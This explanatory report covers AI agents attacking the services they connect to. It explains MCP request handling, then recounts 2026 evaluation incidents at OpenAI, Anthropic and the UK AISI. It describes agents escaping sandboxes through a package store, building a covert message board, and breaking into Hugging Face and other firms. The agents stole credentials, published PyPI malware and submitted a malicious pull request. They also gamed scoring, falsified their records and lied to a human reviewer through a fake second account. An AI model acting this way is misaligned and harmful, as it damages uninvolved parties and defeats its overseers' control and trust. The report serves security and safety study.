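# AI agents as attackers of the services they connect to

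## How agents connect to services, and what the service sees

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a task without a person choosing each one. Most of those tools connect to services that somebody else runs. A coding agent downloads shared software from a package registry, reads and writes files on a code host, and looks things up through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or actions from another.

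In 2026 some agents attacked the services they connected to. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A service has three main defences of its own against such agents. Authorization determines what a caller may do, rate limits cap how many requests it may make in a given period, and anomaly detection looks for unusual activity. All three depend on what the service can learn about the calling program, which is less than one might expect.

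### One request, start to finish

A language model on its own only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that the model suggests steps and "you become its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email one at a time. In an agent, this work is done by the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls.

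Many of those calls go to a tool server, a service that offers functions agents can call, such as searching files or querying a database. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way for agents to discover and call these functions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

The *Architecture overview* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant on a programmer's laptop. It creates one client for each server it connects to, and the client handles the messages to and from that server. The server is the program that offers the tools. It may run on the user's machine or remotely, where it typically serves many clients at once. Arcade.dev, a vendor of agent software, places the client inside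 the harness. In this picture, the model and harness are on the user's side, and the remote server is on the service's side.

Suppose a product manager asks an agent, "Which bugs did customers report this week?" The company keeps its bug reports with an outside tracking service, which runs a remote tool server. The manager has already logged in to the tracker and approved the agent's access, so the harness holds an access token, a digital credential that shows a service what the caller may do. The token's scope, the set of actions and data it permits, covers only reading bug reports. The request then goes as follows.

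1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a formal statement of the inputs that the tool expects. The server may leave out tools that the token's scope does not permit.
2. The harness gives the model this list together with the manager's question.
3. The model picks the search tool and writes the inputs for it: reports from customers, last seven days. So far the tracking service has received only the request for its list of tools.
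4. The harness may show the call to the manager for approval. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but this is advice, and an operator who wants the agent to work through the night can leave the step out.
5. The client sends the call to the server, with the token attached.
6. The server checks the token. It should refuse one that has expired or that another service's authorization system issued. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow for the action, the server refuses the call and can name the permission that is missing.
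7. The server runs the search and returns the results. The harness passes them to the model, which either calls another tool or answers the manager.

Steps 5 and 6 recur with every call. The Model Context Protocol (2025) makes authorization optional, but a client that uses it must attach the token to every web request, even when the requests belong together. The harness attaches the token, so the model does not need to handle it. This separation is weaker if the agent can also run commands on the machine where the harness keeps the token.

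Many services have no tool server. Package registries and code hosts are older than MCP, and an agent with a command line reaches them as a programmer's scripts do. The exchange is roughly the same, except that many registries let anyone download software without a token.

### What the service can observe

In the example, the tracking service sees a token, the network address the call came from, the call itself and its arrival time. The token identifies an account and a scope. The call contains the tool's name and inputs. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, the tool's name also appears in a header outside the message body, so a rate limiter can count calls to each tool without reading the body.

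The client can also state the name and version of its software. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes this field optional, warns that the protocol does not verify it, and advises developers against relying on it for security decisions. A service therefore cannot be sure which agent is calling, or whether the caller is an agent at all. Even if a service could block all agents, it could lose a lot of usage by doing so. Honeycomb, a company that sells software-monitoring tools, told the Model Context Protocol project that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

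The service does not receive the manager's question or the model's reasoning. The Model Context Protocol is designed to keep the full conversation with the host, and a server should not be able to read it or "see into" other servers. The privacy case for this is strong, since few people would want a bug tracker to read everything they tell their assistant. But the conversation would also hold the best evidence of an attack. A request to export every customer record looks the same to the service whether the account's owner wanted a backup or a stranger planted the instruction. And because each service sees only its own traffic, neither sees the whole attack when an agent copies secrets out of one and sends them away through another.

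The service often cannot identify the person responsible either. Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias point out in *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation* that agents may use delegated credentials, accounts that belong to software, or synthetic identities, all of which are hard to trace to a person. The network address may lead only to a cloud provider that rents machines to thousands of customers.

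The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, and the server must not treat two requests as parts of one conversation merely because they came over the same connection. Developers had asked for this change so that any copy of a server could answer any request. It also makes an agent's actions slightly harder to reconstruct, because requests are no longer grouped by session. The service can still group them by token, address, or identifiers that it issues and requires callers to send back. Callers can also attach tracing labels that link related requests, but an attacker has no reason to label them honestly.

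A tool server can request more information by answering a call with a question for the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use this to get the user's confirmation before running a query that would delete data. But the answer comes back through the same client, so the service has no proof that a person gave it.

### Servers that attack agents, and the reverse

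Most research on MCP security concerns the opposite danger, a malicious server that harms the agent's user. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) covers tools that conceal harmful code behind a useful function, and servers that flood a client with messages. *AgentBound* (2025) assumes an adversary who controls one or more servers and wants the user's files or other resources. In one of its cases, the "rug pull", a server behaves well until users trust it, then adds malicious instructions to a tool's description. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and sorts the attacks by who ought to stop them. It also assumes adversaries who control tools, servers or other parts of the supply chain.

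The emphasis on protecting the person running an agent is understandable, since the agent may be able to reach their private files and passwords. But it leaves the operator of an honest server with much less guidance. Zavodchik and colleagues, who work at Akamai, make nearly the same complaint. Akamai has a commercial interest here because it sells protection for websites and APIs, but the gap they describe is real. They mostly consider an attacker who connects to a tool server directly, though their observation about tool descriptions applies equally to an attacking agent. The descriptions help a model choose the right tool, but an intruder can also read them to learn what the service can do. They overstate the problem when they say that MCP leaves authentication undefined. The protocol defines a scheme for remote servers, but the scheme is optional, so a careless operator can still put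 a server online with no check on callers.

Both dangers can occur in the same incident if a malicious server takes over an agent and the agent then attacks someone else's service.

### Three ways an agent becomes the attacker

An agent is hijacked when an outsider takes over its behaviour or credentials. The outsider usually does this by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes injection through a tool's description or results as the canonical attack on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the bug-tracker example, a customer's report might contain an instruction to any agent that reads it, and a susceptible agent would follow it using the manager's permissions. An outsider who steals the token can use the service without going through the agent. According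 to MCP, requests with a stolen token "appear legitimate" to the server. In both cases, the account's owner has done nothing wrong and may not know about the attack.

An agent can also attack a service because a human attacker directs it to. The attacker chooses the accounts, the network addresses and the pace of the attack, and can discard an account once the service blocks it.

The remaining possibility is a misaligned action, which is harmful or unauthorized and which neither the agent's operator nor an outsider asked for. It can happen during an ordinary task, when the agent meets an obstacle, such as a file it lacks permission to read, and breaks in to get past it. The operator would usually want to stop this, so if the service can identify the operator, calling them may be more effective than blocking the agent again.

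The requests may be identical in all of these cases, but the cases differ in who can stop the agent and whether cutting off the account punishes a culprit or a victim. Some incidents combine more than one case. If a tester tells an agent to break into a practice network, and on the way it breaks into a real company's server, the attack on the company is a misaligned action because nobody asked for it.

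### What the service stands to lose

The mildest harm is probing, in which an agent sends requests to learn what a service offers and where it is weak. MCP makes this somewhat easier because its rules encourage servers to explain why a call failed so that the model can correct itself. Zavodchik and colleagues note that detailed error messages also help an attacker map the systems behind the tool.

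An agent may use its permissions for a purpose the account's owner never agreed to, even though every call is within the token's scope. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Each is harmless alone, but together they can be used to email a private document outside the organization. This is data theft, and it can happen on a far larger scale when one service holds many customers' records and fails to check which ones a caller may see.

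An agent can overload a service without malicious intent. Zavodchik and colleagues observe that an agent with a complicated goal may make hundreds of tool calls in quick succession, and that several agents may do so at once. The service can slow down or fail, and if its tools rely on paid services, the operator also has to pay for their use.

Finally, an agent can use a service to relay requests or store data. A tool that fetches web pages for its callers makes its requests from inside the service's network, and without proper restrictions it may reach internal machines that outsiders cannot. A service that accepts uploads can hold stolen data, or messages for other agents to collect. This may leave the service's own data untouched and appear in its logs only as a customer saving files.

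### Why so much of the evidence comes from tests

Much of the detailed evidence on agents attacking services comes from cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The tester gives an agent a computer, some tools and a target. The task is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into the target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target is normally in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching real systems.

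Developers protect the public versions of their strongest models with cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block harmful hacking requests or outputs. Testers often switch these off, because otherwise a failed task could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that a filter blocked it. Developers and governments also want to know what the model can do if the safeguards fail, because attackers look for ways around filters and may use models that have none.

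Test conditions affect how far the results apply to ordinary use. The testers have told the agent to hack something, so attacking a system outside the test is closer to its task than it would be for an agent booking a flight. The filters on a public model might also have blocked the attempt. But test agents can reach outside services, because some sandboxes have holes and some tests allow internet access on purpose. Those services then face a capable model with its filters off.

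## The July 2026 attack on Artifactory and Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandbox had a hole of this kind in July 2026. Agents taking a cyber evaluation reached the internet through a service OpenAI had given them for downloading software, then broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines, collected passwords and keys, and copied private data and four private code repositories. They also used accounts and computers belonging to people unconnected with the test.

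This is the best-documented case of agents attacking services, because both OpenAI, which was testing the agents, and Hugging Face, the victim, have published accounts. OpenAI could base its technical report on its own logs and the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on an outside machine they had used, according to a passage from the company quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It could therefore see much of what the agents did, but had to infer their reasons.

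Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote a third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after examining about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company took no part in their conclusions beyond giving feedback, but it supplied the data, set the dates they could look at, and could remove non-public information. Because there was far too much material for three people to read, they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it lied to them.

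### The package store

The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which each task is to build a working attack that uses a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed a way to install software packages.

OpenAI used Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies for its users. OpenAI ran its own instance inside its research network, and many of the agents reached it with the same credential. Some agents could contact almost nothing else outside the sandbox. Unlike them, Artifactory had a connection to the outside world.

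Agents began misusing Artifactory in the spring, during training runs unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote there to 20 April, though its account of events starts on 8 May. On that day, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, a type of attack called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory.

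Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May other agents started finding notes like this and adding their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not have to break in.

By 26 May, agents had got the request forgery to work, partly by sharing information about it in their notes, and could reach the internet through Artifactory. On the same day, agents with limited web access through a different OpenAI service found the access tokens of six Hugging Face users, which were already exposed online. They used these tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, then put a small relay program on the company's hosting service that let them visit other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting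 this episode with the July break-in. An agent had first tried an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, about two months before the break-in.

The attack on Artifactory escalated on 26 June, when agents taking ExploitGym found a zero-day, a weakness unknown to the software's maker, in the way Artifactory renewed access tokens. This let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that ran their commands on the server. A monitoring tool detected some of this activity the next day, but the staff on call let the test continue.

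On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that Artifactory stopped working. The outage led OpenAI to discover the break-in, which it had not done from the earlier signs. Investigators found the unauthorized account and the add-ons on 5 July and took the store offline. OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog and started a fresh copy of the store the next day, blocking the known route to administrator access and removing the shared credential from new test runs. The change also wiped the agents' notes.

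Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The new copy of Artifactory still stood between the sandboxes and the internet. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents.

### A message board made of folder names

The repairs held for about a day and a half. Three attempts to reach outside websites through the new store failed on 6 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, another attempt succeeded, and an agent opened the public bug tracker of an open-source project.

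The agents also needed a new way to communicate. One discovered it could create folders in Artifactory's cache, where the store keeps copies of what it has fetched. Other agents could see the folder names, so the agents could put messages in them. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages.

OpenAI puts the first entry on this board at 16:01 on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. The times probably differ because the agent that started the board spent about seven hours creating test folders before it thought of using them to ask for help. The agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible.

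Other agents understood at once. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 somewhat cryptic notes. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of fragments and store each as a separate entry, so the board grew to about 1.2 million entries.

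About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, though normally with its filters on.

On the board, agents addressed messages to one another by name, claimed ownership of shared equipment, and posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with it. An agent that Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] arrived on the morning of 9 July. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of research notes. PHASEONE[big] then gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while that agent was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

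Most of this work was meant to fool the test's automatic scoring. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations.

Wijk and colleagues think that the agents using the board achieved things that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have. That seems right for the experiments in which one agent gave up its own task to get information that another then used. It is less certain for the rest of what they did, since the agents also quarrelled and duplicated work, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped. The most important effect for the outside services was that once one agent had found a password or a way in, hundreds of others could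 have it within the hour.

### Other people's accounts and machines

On 9 July two agents separately gained root access (full control) on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still blocked one of them from reaching the internet, so it bypassed the controls through Artifactory. Artifactory was built to fetch packages and was awkward for browsing the web. The agents aimed to get an ordinary computer with an open internet connection.

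They found one at Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had put an application online that ran CyberGym, a benchmark with many of the same tasks as ExploitGym, and it let callers submit work without logging in. The agents exploited the application and took full control of the container, the isolated compartment in which it ran. They then used the customer's machine to run scripts, make requests with other people's credentials and pass traffic to other sites. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not breached.

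The accounts disagree about when this began. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July and the first root-level command on the outside machine at 04:01. OpenAI puts the first code run there at 08:30 and the first root access at 11:34. The earlier times are more likely, because Hugging Face had logs from a machine the agents used, and OpenAI's own account has agents sharing a method for attacking the application at 03:32. OpenAI's reconstruction may therefore miss several hours.

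The agents also used credentials they found in a public archive of pasted text to access a user's account at a company that stores software files. OpenAI calls the company only Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used the account to store stolen credentials, responses from other services, and files for the attacks on Hugging Face and Artifactory. OpenAI found no sign that they had harmed the company's systems or data beyond misusing the account.

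The agents used other services as relays without breaking into them. They sent requests through a public tool for testing web traffic and a service that takes screenshots of websites, and returned results through public text-sharing sites.

### Inside Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about their test. Schneier quotes the company's view that the agents wanted the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted clues to how the test was scored.

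At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14, with read and write access, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The difference matters little, because one would have been enough to upload a file under another user's name.

For the rest of that day the agents tried comparatively ordinary methods. They asked for access to restricted datasets, and a few requests succeeded. They also tried to open their own accounts, apparently without success. Some had trouble reaching the site because Hugging Face rejected them as bots when they connected from an OpenAI server.

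The break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face runs machines called dataset server workers, which open the datasets that users upload so others can browse them. At 04:38 the agent that had found the credentials got one of these workers to process a malicious dataset. The worker returned private information from its own files, including credentials for the company's production systems. Less than half an hour later, the production credentials were on the message board.

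Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Wijk and colleagues estimate that there were about 700 attackers in total.

At first the agents could read files on the workers but could not run commands. At 16:07, an agent named JAN183411 gained that ability by exploiting a code-injection weakness in how the workers handled a dataset's configuration. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, which they controlled through a public dataset on Hugging Face. The workers checked this dataset every few seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results to it.

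On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that the attack began with a malicious dataset that used two separate weaknesses to run code. The later accounts by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues agree that the first successful attack only exposed files. These accounts drew on the agents' own transcripts and are probably more accurate on this point.

The agents moved from the workers into the systems that managed those workers. Hugging Face uses Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. On the evening of 11 July, an agent gained root access on one of the underlying production machines. Around midnight, it used a credential from a compromised worker to enter a tool that managed access to the company's clusters. The tool listed about 54 destinations. OpenAI describes the resulting access to one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's but also read-only, so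 at that point the agent could apparently see everything in the cluster but not change anything.

Early on 12 July, less than 13 hours after the first command on a single worker, the agents started their own programs in two connected clusters. In one case, they did so with access to the underlying machine.

Some of the defences worked. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the code-injection attack on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for that worker's machine. The agent could use these to read information about the machine and the program running on it, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. The internal research model caused most of the damage, using other credentials with broader permissions.

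Hugging Face saw much less evidence of how many agents were involved. In the passage that Schneier reproduces, the company refers to "the agent", and its July disclosure describes one automated system working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. That was a sensible reading, because requests from hundreds of agents can pass through the same relay and use the same stolen token. The figure of 700 comes from the message board, which Hugging Face did not run.

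### What the agents took

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The researchers do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, from 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which draws on Hugging Face's figures.

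Some of the most serious thefts began on 12 July, when the agents gathered more credentials from workers in four cloud regions. These included keys to production databases, the company's code store, its internal messaging and dozens of outside services. Late that evening the agents used a stolen key to connect the machine at Modal to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network employees use to reach internal systems. This got them past the network restrictions protecting the company's source code. They began downloading private repositories within two hours and took four in all.

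The attack went deeper as its traffic fell, so a company watching only traffic volume might have thought on the evening of 12 July that the worst was over.

The agents also copied private datasets. Those OpenAI describes in detail were related to the kind of test the agents were taking. The agents copied a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account to the machine at Modal, and a few hours later to OpenAI's own environment through Artifactory. They also encrypted a smaller private CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and stored the parts in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Anyone could have downloaded the parts, but would have needed the key to read them.

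On 13 July the agents changed code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which set off the company's automatic checks. The proposal was closed without being merged, and no altered software was released. This could have been the most harmful step in the attack, because the altered code might have reached everyone who used the software.

Hugging Face told its users on 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and had checked that its published software was clean. The company was still assessing the damage, and its notice did not mention the four repositories or the VPN. OpenAI's later account describes a considerably worse breach, though it agrees about the published software. The agents did add malicious datasets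 and stolen material to the public site, so Hugging Face presumably meant that they had not tampered with other people's work.

The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and its record of their actions ends at 14:14 that day. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing its credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. A few agents were still trying to get in. One reported to the board that a token no longer worked. Another received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait until it recovered.

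### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

While hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, others kept attacking Artifactory. From 9 July they tried to replace trusted test software with their own version. They used another zero-day to make Artifactory store their version under the trusted name, so any machine requesting the original could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 13 July the agents used a further zero-day to run code on Artifactory and steal the key it used to sign access tokens, which let them issue themselves administrator tokens at any time.

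These weaknesses were in a commercial product, so other organizations that ran it may also have been exposed. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a corrected version credit OpenAI with finding eight security flaws. The attack shut down OpenAI's package store, but it also gave JFrog a chance to fix the product for other users.

The final stage took place on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It falls outside the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, so the details come only from OpenAI. Agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to escape from Artifactory's container to the machine running it. In a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model found the stolen signing key and the code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone on the network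 could read. They used the key to become administrators without having to repeat the original break-in.

From there, the agents gained administrator control over one of OpenAI's clusters. They read 956 entries in the company's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created new entry points from the internet that may have exposed some internal systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

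An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. The company had already cancelled two of them after finding them in its own investigation, where it had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory.

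Willison (2026) observes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

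## Attacks on outside services during Anthropic and UK government tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of its own cyber evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described break-ins at three organizations. In September Anthropic published a longer account that revised some details and added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

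All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. The prompts said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The prompts also did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack. The cyber classifiers were off, as in OpenAI's test, but here each agent worked alone, for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The agents got into real systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login.

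In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up, arguing that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that view in September because it had found that the models had explained away much of the evidence that the internet was real. The two accounts also differ on some facts, and the September one is more reliable on these because it came from a much longer investigation.

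Nearly all the evidence still comes from Anthropic, which has released one transcript and said in July that it would work to release the others when it could. METR, the evaluator whose staff helped examine the Hugging Face attack, has an agreement to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. METR's other recent work on Anthropic does not replace that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research.

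### A real company with a fictional company's name

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into the chat application of an invented company and find the name of one of its users. Its container was connected directly to the internet. After failing to find the name in the intended target, the agent looked for anything else that belonged to the invented company. It found the online web application of a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. The agent made this mistake in four separate runs.

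In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target. After finding the real company, it needed fewer than 50 more to download the email addresses of all the application's users, 433 by its own count. It then read other user data, found stored secrets, deleted a user's account and downloaded chat histories. In July, Anthropic had mentioned stolen credentials and several hundred rows of data from a live database, but not the deletion. The deletion matters because the company had to repair its records as well as deal with a leak.

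The agent knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the agent could reach the site and the names matched. The attack in this run ended when the application's backend stopped responding. None of the four runs stopped because the agent had recognized a real business.

The agent also found signs of earlier visitors, including an account with the address "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects another AI agent had created. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a very similar case on 4 August. One of its models was also taking a test built by Irregular and believed it had no internet access. It exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

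Neither company names its victim, so it is unclear whether this was the same site. That would not be surprising, because testers run the same exercise many times, often on several companies' models, and one badly chosen name can lead a series of attackers to the same small business.

### Malware on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 carried out the attack that worries Anthropic most. Its task was to break into a different fictional company. Within about 30 actions, it found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet. It also read that one of the target's users regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the user to install it. Anthropic thinks something like this may have been the intended solution, though presumably not on the real PyPI.

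The agent had the most trouble opening a PyPI account. It had settled on its plan by about its 70th action but did not publish anything until about its 1,400th. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

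The agent then published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July Anthropic said only that these were real systems and that one belonged to a security company. By September it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. No ordinary programmer seems to have run the code, so the attack was less harmful than it first appeared. But one vendor's scanner exposed its own credentials while installing the package, and the agent used them to enter the vendor's live database.

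PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package in less than an hour, which is quick for a registry that accepts uploads from strangers. (Anthropic first gave the time as about 90 minutes in its September account, then corrected it.) But the removal could not undo the theft of the vendor's credentials, and it did not deter the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

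PyPI itself lost very little. Mythos 5 used it to deliver code to other people's machines. The vendor that was harmed had never been a target, and Mythos 5 did not know the vendor existed when it uploaded the package.

### A scan of about 9,000 targets

An internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, was given the task of attacking machines it could reach through a gateway. Its prompt also said there was no internet access, but the model could reach the internet through the target machines. Its main target was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down automatically while the model was still working on it. In July Anthropic had said only that the model could not reach its target.

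The agent reached the public internet while looking for the missing machine. It ran several checks to see whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, at first because it thought a neighbouring address might hold the flag. It assumed that the live machines it found were other competitors' targets in the exercise.

The scan led to one break-in. The September account first said that the agent had got into several neighbouring systems, but Anthropic corrected this on 10 September to say that it had tried several and entered one. The victim's application had a debugging page that exposed credentials and a well-known type of weakness in how it handled database queries. The agent used passwords and access tokens to get in, downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the system remotely.

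More than 450 actions after it began breaking into its neighbours, the agent noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. It is the only one of these agents that gave up an attack because it realized the victim was real, although Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck. Even one success in 9,000 matters, because an agent can scan with very little effort and the security of the other applications does not protect the owner of the weak one.

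### The January case

The oldest of the four attacks involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its task impossible by giving the target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It identified its mistake and tried to end the task with a command meant for that purpose, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The agent tried seven more times to give up.

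The agent then explored its surroundings and found the same kind of route to the internet that the research model would later use. The route led it to an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. A password in a file on the machine gave the agent administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. The attack ended when the agent used up its token budget, the total amount of text the model could process in the run.

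Anthropic has studied this case in less depth than the others and does not think it was more severe. It shows how a small fault can harm an outside party. The agent would have stopped but could not, so it kept looking for something to attack. The victim heard about it only after Anthropic found the transcript in August, about seven months after the incident.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It was running seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, to compare the ranges. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

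According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. It did not explain what they could use the internet for. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people and services in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5.

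| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One agent, which ran for about 34.5 hours, took many of Mythos 5's 17 actions. It searched GitHub for words related to its task and found myNetwork, an open-source project. It wrongly concluded that taking over the project would get it into the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* traces the mistake to the developer's email address, which used a domain that also appeared in the network records the agent had seen in its sandbox.

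The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer must approve. It described the change as a fix for a crash, but the code contained malware. If the maintainer had accepted the change, anyone who installed the new version could have received the malware.

While it waited, the agent tried several other ways to get the code accepted. It hid a prompt injection in a bug report on another project by the same developer, intended to make the developer's own coding agent run the malicious code. It also emailed two developers under false identities. Some of the emails led to harmful downloads meant to steal GitHub credentials so that the agent could approve the change itself. Willison (2026), describing AISI's diagram of the run, also mentions a fake automated message to the next AI agent that read it, saying that someone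 had already approved the request.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw the pull request and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, altered the code, and claimed that it had accidentally left the malicious part in after private testing. It then used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer and comment that it had found nothing wrong. It planned to post this comment a few minutes after the first account's reply so that the two would not look coordinated. It also used the first account to thank the second for checking.

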